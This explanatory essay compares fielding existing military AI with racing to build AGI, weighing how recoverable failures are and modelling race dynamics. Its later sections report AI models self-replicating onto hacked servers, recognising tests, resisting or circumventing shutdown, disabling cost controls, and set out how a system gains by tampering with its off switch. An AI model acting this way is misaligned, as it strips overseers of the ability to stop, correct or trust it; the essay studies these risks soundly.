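# Military AI accidents and loss of control: comparing the risks of fielding existing AI and racing to AGI

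## The two strategies and what makes a failure recoverable

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) for work that ranges from sorting satellite images to guiding weapons. States that compete over AI, above all the United States and China, can follow two broad strategies. The adoption-first strategy is to field existing AI widely and well, without trying to reach a more powerful kind first. Frontier racing means trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) before a rival does, and accepting less time for safety work along the way. AGI is AI that matches skilled humans at most cognitive tasks. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*).

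Both strategies will produce accidents. The main argument for adopting existing AI first is that a faulty military system of today's kind does limited harm that people can see and repair, while a faulty general system may be impossible to repair. Whether that is right depends on what "recoverable" means, and people use the word in several senses.

### A drone and a research system

Narrow AI is a system that engineers build for one bounded task, such as identifying vehicles in video from a reconnaissance drone. Engineers train the program on many thousands of labelled photographs of vehicles. In each frame, it draws a box around an object, attaches a label such as "tank" or "lorry", and scores how well the object fits the label. An operator looks at the box and decides whether to order a strike. This is called a human in the loop, a rule that a person must approve an action before the system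 takes it. The program cannot plan a campaign or alter its own code. Its typical error is also limited to its task, such as labelling a tractor under a tarpaulin as a rocket launcher. If the operator believes the label, people may die. Afterwards, engineers can retrieve the frame, add more tractors to the training photographs and send out a new version.

An AI company could give a general model access to its code and computing cluster and ask it for a better way to train the next model. Several hundred copies could read the literature, write software and run experiments overnight, and staff would read summaries because nobody would have time to read everything. The resulting model would then take over the job. Rendall and colleagues describe how this cycle could reinforce itself and end in an "intelligence explosion", and they suggest that coding agents' current role in AI engineering is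 arguably its early stage. They also report the sceptics' reply that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production before they change much.

A fault in the drone's program stays in that program, but a fault in the research system's goals could pass into its successor, and into whatever that successor helps build, before anyone knows about it.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, uses "general-purpose AI" for systems that perform a variety of tasks instead of specialising in one function or domain. A frontier model is one of the most capable of these at a given time, so the models that count as frontier change as the field advances. AGI has no settled definition. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Rendall and colleagues set a higher standard,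 the level of the most competent humans on most cognitive tasks. In the essays of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) each used their own definition, but their editors found that most of these included human-level or better performance, general scope and some autonomy. By a low enough standard, the race to AGI is already over, and Rendall and colleagues mention a few writers who think so. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability. Rendall and colleagues suggest it might be as far ahead of us as we are of frogs or fieldmice.

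The distinction between narrow and general AI describes how broad a system's abilities are, not how dangerous it is. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people can lose some degree of control to AI far below the level of superintelligence, and that this has long been possible. Armed forces also use both kinds of AI. The Pentagon's 2026 AI strategy, for example, brings frontier models into military use.

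### Misalignment and loss of control

A misaligned system pursues goals that its makers and users did not intend. Humans have lost control of an AI system when they can no longer stop or correct it. Misalignment and loss of control can occur separately. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) point out that strong enough safety measures might keep even an unaligned system under control, and they hold that a perfectly aligned system remains controllable. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, however, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) of Apollo Research expect that malfunctions could still cause a loss of control after engineers had solved alignment.

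Definitions of loss of control differ on whether people can get control back, which is the point that matters most for comparing risks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves the term for cases where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes loss of control as having no clear path back, and includes cases where people cede control passively as well as cases where a system undermines it. The definition in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as Stix and colleagues read it, does not imply irreversibility. The most useful distinction is in Gruetzemacher's *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), which separates "extremely costly" cases from "impossible" ones because the former call for a response plan, while the latter are irreversible and can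 only be prevented.

Experts disagree about how likely loss of control is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, using evidence from before December 2025, judged that AI systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, but at levels too low to cause loss of control. It noted that some experts find the scenario implausible, while others think it could lead to human extinction. Uuk and colleagues rated 19 studies on how well each measured what it claimed to measure, and judged the evidence "weakly plausible", which is a rating of the evidence rather than an estimate of probability. Their review covers only models released up to mid-2025, which are already old in this field.

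### Three tests

A failure is recoverable only when its damage has a limit, someone notices it in time, and people can stop the system and correct it.

A ceiling on damage is reliable only if it doesn't depend on the part that fails. A drone that carries two missiles can misfire at most two, however bad its software. But if the entire fleet runs the same software, one flaw can appear in every aircraft at once. In such a correlated failure, many copies of one system fail in the same way at the same time, so the relevant ceiling is the number of missiles the whole fleet carries. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* raises the same possibility for AI agents that share a base model, though it found little evidence of it yet in deployed systems.

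"In time" means while people can still halt the damage well short of that ceiling. The drone's error leaves evidence, a picture and a crater, but people can still miss it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, in which people corrected a machine's wrong suggestions less often when the correction took extra effort. Researchers call the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it automation bias, and it weakens the second test for narrow systems as much as for general ones. With general systems, a dangerous capability could also go unnoticed until after release because, the same report notes, models have become better at telling a test from real use. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* says loss of control will most likely emerge gradually. That gives people more time to notice, but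 there may be no single event to alert them.

The third test has two parts, which Gruetzemacher calls containment, which halts the incident, and threat neutralisation, which removes its cause. He warns that relaxing containment before the threat is neutralised puts everyone back where they started. For an accident, containment can work like a trading halt on a stock exchange or the emergency shutdown of a reactor, where breaking the connection stops the process. But Gruetzemacher suggests that a system working against its responders might leave dormant copies on scattered devices and start again once containment is relaxed. Uuk and colleagues regard a system that resists correction as "qualitatively harder to recover from" than one that merely behaves unpredictably.

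However, the third test can fail without any resistance. A developer who publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) for anyone to download cannot recall all the copies, even if a flaw turns up later.

The Boeing 737 MAX is a familiar case from civil aviation. A piece of its flight-control software, which used no AI, could push the aircraft's nose down because of one faulty sensor. One airliner crashed in October 2018 and another in March 2019, killing 346 people. Regulators around the world then grounded the type, Boeing rewrote the software, and the American regulator cleared the aircraft to fly again in November 2020. The damage was limited, since each flight endangered only the people on board and those beneath it. Regulators could stop the system completely by grounding it, and engineers could find and fix the fault. The record is poor on the middle test, because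 the first crash gave enough information to raise the alarm but regulators grounded the fleet only after the second. Stix and colleagues note that "loss of control" in aviation can mean an aircraft's departure from its intended flight path. In that sense the pilots of both airliners lost control. In the sense that AI researchers use, nobody lost control of the 737 MAX, because the regulators' order to stop flying it worked the first time.

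Stix and colleagues grade loss of control on two axes close to these tests: severity, or how many people an event harms and how badly, and persistence, or how hard it is to interrupt. They call an event that is low on both a "deviation". A "bounded" loss of control causes great damage that people can contain with difficulty, and a "strict" one is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction. Their scheme has no separate axis for whether people notice an event in time. A scheme for military systems needs one, because a drone strike is over in seconds and a commander who learns of the error an hour later can no longer interrupt it.

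Recoverability also depends on a system's surroundings. Gruetzemacher argues that engineers can move recovery in some scenarios from "impossible" to "extremely costly" with measures that do not rely on outwitting the AI, such as hardware that demands cryptographic authorisation before an autonomous machine acts, or power supplies that people can cut by hand. Conversely, connecting the vehicle-recognition program directly to the missile, with no operator, removes most of the chance to notice a mistake before it kills someone, even though the software is as narrow as before.

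### What people get back

Boeing's 737 MAX returned to service after two crashes, but the 346 deaths could not be undone. "Recovery" can refer to at least four things, and people often mistake a claim about one for a claim about another.

If a drone's program labels a bus as a troop carrier and the operator fires, engineers may repair the program within a week, but the passengers who were killed cannot be brought back. The military and political situation may or may not recover. The government responsible may apologise, pay compensation and persuade the other side to hold back. Or the other side may retaliate that night, and repairing the software won't stop the war that follows. In nearly every version of this accident, humanity's control of its own future is unaffected.

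Loss of life is the hard case for the idea of a recoverable failure. If a failure counted as recoverable only when nobody died, few weapons accidents would qualify and the comparison between strategies would be over before it began. Defenders of adoption first therefore have to mean that the system, the situation and humanity's future recover, and they must say how many deaths they would accept in a failure they call recoverable. They should not rely on the recovery of humanity's future alone, because by that standard a war that killed hundreds of millions would count as recoverable if the survivors rebuilt.

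### Irreversible catastrophe

Philosophers have studied the fourth sense under the name of existential risk. Nick Bostrom introduced the term in 2002, and in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) he defined it as a risk that threatens the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth, or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable development. The essay *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* compares his definitions with a shorter one by the philosopher Toby Ord, who defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) explains that losing this potential means getting locked into a bad set of futures, and he distinguishes three cases: extinction, a collapse of civilisation with no recovery, and an "unrecoverable dystopia", in which civilisation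 survives in a terrible form that it cannot leave.

An irreversible catastrophe, then, is an event that permanently destroys most of what humanity could have become. Scale alone is not enough. *Existential catastrophe*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, classes a worldwide collapse from which people later recover as a global catastrophe but not an existential one.

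People living through a disaster can't be sure whether it is recoverable. A tyranny that ruled the whole world for three centuries and then fell would not be an existential catastrophe in hindsight, but it may well have been one judged by the odds of recovery in its first year. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) treats the choice between looking back and looking forward as one of several open questions about the concept. A government choosing an AI strategy can only look forward, so it has to count events that leave a very small chance of recovery as irreversible catastrophes.

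Loss of control to an AI system is one possible route to such an outcome, but the two do not match exactly. Gruetzemacher allows that some scenarios in which people never regain control would stop short of extinction and leave a diminished future that lasts indefinitely. Ord's other categories could also come about without an AI disobeying anyone. A nuclear war might cause a collapse without recovery, or a state might use an obedient AI to impose a dystopia on everyone else.

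### Four positions

Those who favor adopting existing AI first argue that a state can get much of the benefit of AI from systems it already has access to, and that failures in those systems mostly pass the three tests. Opponents of racing argue that a hurried attempt to build AGI risks a failure that passes none of them. Rendall and colleagues add that a state that races may also be overtaken or set off a war. Advocates of racing respond that the first country to build superintelligence could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all others, so falling behind would be the unrecoverable loss for every other country. Others argue that the potential harm from existing military AI has no upper limit, because conventional and nuclear forces share sensors and communications (nuclear entanglement), and a mistake by ordinary software in a crisis could lead to a nuclear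 exchange.

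## The case for fielding existing AI first

Writers who want states to field existing AI first disagree about why. Some doubt that AGI is near, so they see a race towards it as a waste of money and attention. Others think it is near and that nobody will be able to control it. News of rapid progress weakens the first argument and strengthens the second.

### A contest over adoption

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who worked on emerging technology at the Pentagon, and Lauren Kahn, also a former Pentagon official, base their case on doubt that superintelligence is imminent. In *The Cost of the AGI Delusion*, a September 2025 article in *Foreign Affairs*, they advised the United States to treat its AI race with China as a marathon.

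Advocates of a sprint to AGI argue that whoever builds it first could lock out the competition. Horowitz and Kahn reply that without an agreed definition of AGI, no government knows where the finish line is. They also note that earlier inventions spread slowly. Alessandro Volta made a battery in 1799 and Nikola Tesla developed alternating current in the late 1880s, yet most homes didn't get a power outlet until many years later, and no single actor captured the market for electricity. The modern combustion engine was invented in Germany in 1876, but the American Ford Motor Company dominated the early car market because of the way it built cars.

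About six weeks later Horowitz gave the military version of the argument to Lindsay in *Are We Ready?*, a podcast series from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR). The Prussian army that beat France in 1870 relied on the railway, the rifle and the telegraph, none of which Prussians had invented. Britain invented the aircraft carrier but used it as a spotter for battleships. He allows for exceptions such as stealth aircraft, which gave the United States an enormous lead because they were expensive and complicated and, with no civilian buyers, there was no commercial industry to help a rival catch up. AI has huge commercial markets, so he expects companies to keep overtaking one another and a country that falls behind in adoption to have the chance to recover.

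The war in Ukraine shows how much a modest piece of AI can add. In *AGI and the Future of Warfare*, an interview with Schneider, *The Economist*'s defence editor Shashank Joshi said that elite pilots of first-person-view drones hit their targets up to 70–75% of the time and average pilots perhaps 15–20%, partly because jamming cuts the signal. With software that recognises the target and steers the drone over the last stretch, from 100 metres to as much as 2 kilometres, he said the rate rises above 80% after about half an hour of training. His figures come from operators and developers, so they are rough and may overstate the software's performance. Even so, a gain of that kind does not require a frontier model.

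On this view, the hard part is getting organisations to use existing AI. Horowitz and Kahn cite industry surveys in which 88% of AI pilot projects never reached production. They want the American government to spend billions on procurement, repair its data systems, and train its staff, including to recognise automation bias. They note that China aims for widespread adoption across industries by 2027, although it also invests in AGI. The Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) makes a similar argument, but puts more weight on public trust and says China may be years ahead in deployment.

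Horowitz and Kahn's claim is about priorities and about who wins. They do not ask officials to stop thinking about AGI, and they accept that some of the policies they favour would bring more advanced systems sooner. Their claim does not depend on military AI failing safely, so anyone using it as an argument about accidents has to show that separately.

### A year of progress

Their forecast of "not imminent" is now the weakest part of the case. In September 2025 they listed shallow reasoning, brittle generalisation and the lack of long-term memory among the faults that language models had kept since 2022, and they described OpenAI's GPT-5, then a month old, as a normal advance. GPT-5 is no longer at the frontier. In November 2026 Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported for *Defense One*, which covers the American military, that experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as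 soon as 2027, and that AI is speeding up research, which could create a runaway loop. Forecasts like the 2027 date have been wrong before. The effect on research is harder to dismiss, because it influences how fast the rest of the field will move. The "not imminent" forecast may still be right, but a government can no longer plan as though it were certain.

The rest of the argument depends less on when AGI arrives. Even if it arrived soon, the race might have no clear finish line, and armed forces would still need time to turn AGI's results into equipment. Horowitz told Schneider that a sudden jump in capability "might be true", and that AGI might help with radar-evading materials, batteries or ways to find submarines. But he objected to the assumption that a technical breakthrough is the same as government adoption.

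A runaway loop of AI self-improvement would do more damage to the case, because a lead of a few months might then widen instead of closing. An analyst in The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* argues that a three-month gap between models can disappear quickly if the other side is better at putting AI to work. That is plausible while progress is steady. *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* makes the choice of strategy depend on whether progress leads to superintelligence. If it does, even a narrow lead could prove decisive and justify massive spending at the frontier. If AI stays "bounded and jagged", brilliant at code or mathematics but poor at judgement, adoption deserves priority.

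Since the article, Horowitz has restated the core of the argument, telling Lindsay that the history of technology makes a single AI breakthrough with "no coming back" from it unlikely, while acknowledging a real debate on the point. More of his published work in 2026 dealt with the risks of adoption itself. CFR lists a February piece by him and Kahn titled *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*. In May he discussed a new article on AI and strategic stability with Greitens and Vest (2026), covering automation bias, the opposite problem of algorithm aversion (people rejecting a machine's advice even when it is good), and the dangers of conflict at "machine speed".

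### Tool AI and closed gates

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, starts from the opposite forecast. In an October 2024 essay, he argued that AGI will probably arrive before anyone knows how to control it, so nobody would win a race to build it. He proposed going "full steam ahead" instead with what he calls tool AI, which people can control and use to achieve specific goals. He would regulate AI like medicines and aircraft, requiring makers to show that a product is safe before selling it. The standards would be numerical, like the requirement he cites that jet engines fail less than once in a million hours. A company that could not give a comparable figure for its AGI would have to wait, and for potentially uncontrollable systems the rule would cover development as well as sale. He expects the United States and China each to adopt such rules out of self-interest,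 since neither government wants a domestic company to build something that overthrows it.

Tegmark's argument relies heavily on defining tool AI as controllable. The definition makes tool AI safe in that respect, but a commander still doesn't know which of the systems on offer are tools. Tegmark counts today's military AI as tool AI because military leaders do not want to lose control of their technology. That is a good reason to expect them to try to keep control, but it doesn't guarantee that they will succeed.

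In *Keep the Future Human* (March 2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who founded the Future of Life Institute with Tegmark and others, gives a test that is easier to apply. He reads the letters of AGI as autonomy, generality and intelligence. A bidding program at an auction is autonomous but neither general nor very capable, and AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, is highly capable but narrow. AI with two of the properties is more useful and takes major effort to manage. Aguirre wants to keep AI with high levels of all three from being built, and he cites forecasters who gave AGI, by some definition, a 25% chance of arriving within one to two years. A drone that finishes its attack alone is autonomous but narrow, so he would allow it, though it would be among the tools that need careful management.

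To prevent the development of AGI, Aguirre relies mainly on limiting computing power, which is easier to measure than capability. Developers would report any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP (individual arithmetic operations). Governments would ban training with more than 10^27 FLOP in total and running a model at more than 10^20 FLOP per second. Only a few companies make the specialised chips, so inspectors would have few places to check. Developers of a system with all three properties would also be strictly liable for the harm it did and would need a licence backed by quantitative guarantees.

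He acknowledges that pushing hard on one of the properties tends to raise the others, and that caps become less strict over time. In image recognition, the computation needed for a given performance has fallen by a factor of 2.5 each year. If frontier models followed the same curve, after three years 10^27 FLOP would achieve what had taken about 1.6 × 10^28 at the start, and regulators would have to cut the cap to roughly 6 × 10^25 to keep it equally strict.

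His main reason for accepting these drawbacks is that humanity may get no second attempt if it rushes to build AGI and fails. If it waits until it can build AGI safely, nearly everyone still gets the benefits later, though cures for disease would be delayed, which he calls a real cost. The argument weakens if rivals refuse to wait, so his case, like Tegmark's, depends on the United States and China each deciding against superintelligence.

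Aguirre is stricter than Tegmark about weapons. He thinks any AI in weaponry and command systems must be trustworthy and secure, "which current AI simply is not", so he doesn't support using today's models in war. He says governments should first fund an Apollo-scale programme to produce secure chips, off-switches that provably work, and software without exploitable flaws.

### The correction loop

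None of these writers shows that a faulty weapon will do limited harm. For that the adoption case depends on a routine that armed forces already use, in one form or another, for aircraft and ammunition. For the drone program that mistakes covered tractors for rocket launchers, the routine runs like this:

1. Testing. Engineers run the program on pictures it has never met, including some they chose to fool it, and record how often it errs. Aguirre's standard for a guarantee suits this step: a probability, and a reason to believe it.
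2. Limited fielding. One unit receives the program, for one area and a short list of targets, and an operator approves each strike. Errors that the tests missed should appear while few aircraft carry the software.
3. Incident report. Someone compares what the drone hit with what the program said was there. From the air a burnt tractor may look much like a burnt launcher, so the report may have to come from soldiers on the ground or from the other side.
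4. Grounding. A commander orders every unit to stop using the program, and the order has to reach them all.
5. Repair. Engineers retrain the program on the frames it got wrong and repeat all the old tests, because retraining can spoil what used to work.
6. Return to service. The program goes back to one unit before the rest.

The feedback loop needs someone who is responsible for the result. Horowitz is confident that the United States will always have a human responsible for the use of force, but he does not mean that someone will watch every weapon until impact, since nobody supervises a bullet after firing it. He expects jamming to make more autonomy in weapons hard to avoid. That would weaken the feedback loop, because a drone that flies its last two kilometres without a radio link may send back no picture of what it struck. The incident report then lacks its best evidence, and the engineers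 have no frames to learn from.

### Harm before correction

The simplest measure of how well the loop limits damage is:

harm before correction = faulty actions per day × days until someone stops the system

Suppose a system carries out 50 engagements a day and a fault makes 4% of them wrongful, or two a day. If commanders ground it after three days, there will have been six wrongful engagements. At 1,000 engagements a day, the same fault would cause 120 in three days.

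| Engagements per day | Faulty per day (4%) | Time until grounding | Wrongful engagements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 3 days | 6 |
| 1,000 | 40 | 3 days | 120 |
| 1,000 | 40 | 14 days | 560 |
| 1,000 | 40 | 3.6 hours | 6 |

To keep the harm at six, the larger force has to find the fault, decide what to do and reach every unit in under four hours. That scale is realistic. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reports in *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026) that the United States struck more than 13,000 targets in its war on Iran and used AI to help plan operations. A fault affecting 1% of 13,000 targets would mean 130 errors.

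Assuming a three-day delay for both forces slightly overstates the larger force's disadvantage, because frequent errors come to light sooner. If people recognise and report one wrongful engagement in ten, the first report comes on average after ten of them, which takes five days at the smaller scale and six hours at the larger. But the time a headquarters needs to believe the report and issue an order does not shrink in the same way. If that takes a day, the small force adds two wrongful engagements and the large one adds 40.

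The formula also leaves out the mistakes people would have made without the machine. If unaided crews misidentify 3% of targets, the faulty program adds only one wrongful engagement per hundred, or 1.5 over three days at 50 engagements a day. Horowitz thinks algorithms may come to identify targets more accurately than people, and where they do, grounding them would also lead to deaths. That prospect makes a commander slower to ground a system that is right 96% of the time, especially in the middle of a battle.

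Correlated failure is one way a small number of wrongful engagements can become a large one. Twenty units that each carry out 50 engagements a day carry out 1,000 in total. If each unit runs different software, and each version has a 5% chance of carrying the fault, there is about a 64% chance that at least one unit has it, but the harm is then usually about six or twelve wrongful engagements in three days. If all twenty share one program, there is a 95% chance of no harm and a 5% chance of 120 wrongful engagements in the same period. The average is six in both cases, so a planner who looks only at averages will miss the difference, though an opponent would notice 120 wrongful strikes in three days.

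Buying from several suppliers could keep a flaw in one system from affecting the whole force, if the suppliers did not all train on the same pictures. In the Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'*, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, calls it irresponsible to rely on any one partner, though he was speaking about dependence on a company rather than shared flaws.

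For fast systems, a day can be too long a unit for counting errors. Paul Scharre, a military-AI specialist at CNAS, said in an interview with Rodriguez that cyberwarfare already moves at machine speed. A cyber tool that took 1,000 actions a minute with the same 4% fault would make 7,200 errors in three hours, before most headquarters had decided how to respond. CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026) focuses on how people can keep control of warfare at that pace. Scharre's proposals include "circuit breakers", which in principle can halt a system without waiting for a person to work out what has gone wrong.

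A simpler safeguard is to cap the number of engagements per day. With a cap of 100, a force would carry out 12 wrongful engagements in three days, however quickly the software could work. Commanders would lose much of the speed that made them want the system, and current American policy favors speed. According to The Cipher Brief, the AI strategy that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed in January 2026 treats moving too slowly as a greater risk than moving imperfectly.

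## The case that racing risks a failure no one can correct

An order to ground a drone works because the drone does nothing to prevent it. Opponents of racing doubt that a similar order would work on a misaligned general system, such as the research system described earlier if training had left it with a goal slightly different from the one its staff intended. Such a system could copy itself beyond any limit its makers had set, behave well while people watched it, and resist being switched off. Copying and concealment would affect how far the damage spread before anyone acted, but resistance could make the loss of control permanent.

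### Copies

The damage a drone can do is limited by the missiles someone supplies it with. A general model consists of weights and software that can run on any hardware with enough capacity, so if it copied itself, the damage would be limited only by what all the copies together could reach. Rendall and colleagues argue that a superintelligence could spread through the internet as computer viruses do, and that AI systems able to copy themselves could come to outnumber people. Some copies might break into critical systems to gain bargaining power. Others might send their source code to foreign governments and promise to help them dominate the world, a possibility the paper takes from the writer Lukas Gloor.

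Current models can already do part of this. In the experiments behind *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), models broke into a vulnerable server and installed a working copy there, and the copies went on to attack new targets. A fairly small model, Qwen3.6-27B, passed through four machines on three continents after a single prompt, using a different security flaw at each step. Within a year the success rate rose from 6% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 to 81% for Claude Opus 4.6.

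The main doubt is what would happen outside such a test, since the servers had flaws that the models could exploit and a person had started the process. A frontier model needs far more specialised hardware than a small one, so a runaway copy might have to hide in one of a limited number of large data centres, whose owners would probably notice someone else using their chips. Copying by itself also harms nobody. The experiments are good evidence that makers can't count on a model staying where they put it, but much weaker evidence that copies could survive a determined search.

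### Behaviour under observation

Reinforcement learning is a training method that strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, regardless of why the system behaves that way. A model whose goal is to help its users can therefore behave identically in training to one that helps them only because help earns reward. The difference might appear later, when the system has more freedom. Rendall and colleagues add that models can recognise a test and sometimes adapt their actions to it, which makes the difference harder to detect.

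The kind of testing that exposes the drone program's mistakes is less reliable for a system that can recognise tests. Passing more of them may only confirm that the system behaves well when tested, and engineers acting in good faith could then let it train its successor.

Rendall and colleagues say that experts disagree about whether people would detect a misaligned system before it was in control. One reason for optimism is that the system would have to hide its misalignment in every copy and every situation. Earlier, less capable systems would probably do this badly, which would give people some warning. Researchers have caught current models deceiving people, but this evidence is hard to interpret because it leaves out any deception that went undetected.

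Test awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) point out in *Instrumental Choices* that a model may be playing the part the story seems to call for when a test resembles fiction. They therefore built seven realistic, low-stakes computer tasks. They scored what the model changed on the machine instead of relying on its written reasoning, which may not reflect how it reached a decision.

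### The off switch

In 2012 Nick Bostrom argued that certain intermediate aims, including self-preservation, are useful for a wide range of final goals. A system whose goal is to cure a disease and one whose goal is to raise a company's profits will both achieve more if they keep running. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence, and it is the usual argument that a system would resist shutdown even without any fear of death.

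A system could have an incentive to tamper with its off switch. Suppose it values finishing its task at 100 and being shut down halfway at 40. If it leaves the switch alone, there is a 30% chance that staff will press it, so the expected value is 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 40 = 82. If it tampers with the switch and reduces that chance to 10%, the expected value is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 40 = 94, which is 12 higher.

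The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved a general version in 2024. Under six assumptions, an agent that prefers the outcome it expects if it keeps running to the one it expects if it is shut down will reliably try to prevent the shutdown. One assumption is that the agent cares only about results, not about whether it has tampered with the switch. If the system in the example counted tampering as a loss of 20, it would leave the switch alone. But if finishing the task were worth 1,000, tampering would gain it 0.2 × 960 = 192, and an aversion of 20 would be too small to prevent it. Designers would need to give the system an aversion that grows with the stakes, or one that it does not trade against its other goals.

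Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, gives the most detailed recent criticism of this reasoning. He points out that a system may have many goals, and some of them, such as respect for people's wishes, may count against self-preservation. Showing that survival helps with one goal doesn't establish that it helps with all of them together. The argument also has to cover the case that matters, in which the system's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. A catastrophe would seriously set back many goals, so someone who expects resistance even then has to assume that the system puts little or no weight on human welfare, or that other goals outweigh it. Thorstad also compares Thornley's agent with his dog, which wants to eat something it has found but drops it when asked. An agent's general preferences can differ from its preferences once somebody has made a request.

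Thorstad is equally sceptical about the experiments. He examines a study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave 13 models a series of mathematics problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got round the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When the prompt told them to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the prompt gave shutdown priority over everything else. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that three leading models stopped resisting when the instructions explained how to comply, or when they said that a more capable system would replace the model. Thorstad concludes that most of the resistance came from unclear instructions and a single model, and that nothing in the task could have caused serious harm.

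Newer results from Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues support the same conclusion. In one of their tasks, a model has to save an AI training run that a cost-control system is about to stop. It can store its progress and ask for more time, or it can take a shortcut and disable the controls. Across all seven tasks, ten models took shortcuts like this in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Two of Google's Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86. They took shortcuts in 17% of their runs, against about 2% for the other eight models. But the rate rose by 15.7 percentage points when the researchers blocked the approved route, so that only the shortcut would complete the task. In that situation, a military user would want the system to accept failure.

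These experiments provide little evidence about superintelligence, which Rendall and colleagues see as the real danger. They call it a fallacy that people could simply pull the plug, since a system much cleverer than its operators might persuade them to leave it running, and they compare human control over it to small children trying to control an adult. The political scientist James Fearon objects that nobody can usefully define something that, by hypothesis, we cannot conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply, fairly, that a threat can be hard to conceive of and still be probable, but this gives no reason to think that this particular threat is. The comparison with children also assumes that the system already opposes its operators, which Thorstad disputes. Still, in a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would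 emerge by 2043.

No one has shown that irreversible loss of control is likely, or how to rule it out, so a careful developer would slow down to find out.

### Less time and less restraint

A state racing to AGI accepts few restrictions at home and tries to slow its competitors, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) explain in *Against racing to AGI*. This affects safety in several ways.

The simplest argument is that racing leaves less time for safety research. If racing doubles the speed of development, engineers who would have had a year to study one generation of models, and to use it as a research assistant, get six months before the next one replaces it. Advocates of speed argue that safety research needs advanced models, both to study and to help with the work, so slowing down would hold back safety as well. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this is partly right, but reply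 that the total amount of safety work done before each new level of capability still falls. A developer could make up the loss by assigning twice as many people and AI systems to safety, but a race pulls them towards building the next model.

Racing also removes the main use of much safety research. Developers use evaluations and audits to learn when a model is too dangerous to train further or release. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum adopt the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's idea of a safety range, the highest level of capability that a developer can handle safely. Someone has to be able to stop development before a new model exceeds that range. If a government has decided that stopping means losing, it will continue despite an accurate warning.

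Safety measures may also make systems less capable. Thorstad argues that the proposed methods for making systems accept shutdown carry a high "safety tax" of this kind, and concludes that people should first establish how real the problem is. Developers in a race have no time to do that, and those who skip the safety methods get ahead.

### The model of a race to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) presents a small mathematical model of this pressure. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

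A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the payoff is 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. The team doesn't mind who wins when *e* is 0, but a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster when *e* is 1.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by a margin *D*, and suppose the leader has chosen safety *s*. To win, the follower has to make up the margin by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *D*. Its AI would then work with a probability of about *s* − *D*, so that is also its expected payoff. If it concedes, the leader's AI works with probability *s*, and the follower can expect *s*(1 − *e*). Undercutting is therefore worthwhile when

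*s* − *D* > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *D*/*e*.

If the leader sets its safety above *D*/*e*, the follower will undercut it. Setting it below *D*/*e* would add risk and gain nothing. Armstrong and colleagues therefore conclude that the leader chooses *D*/*e*, or full safety if the margin is at least as large as the enmity.

With a margin of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.4, the follower's choice looks like this:

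| Leader's safety | Follower's payoff from undercutting | Follower's payoff from conceding | Follower's better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.60 | undercut |
| 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.48 | undercut |
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.36 | undercut |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.30 | no difference |
| 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.24 | concede |

The leader ends up at 50% safety, so the chance of disaster is even. If enmity is 1 and the margin is the same, the follower gets nothing from conceding, and the leader's safety falls to 0.2/1, or 20%. That leaves an 80% chance of disaster even though the more capable team has won.

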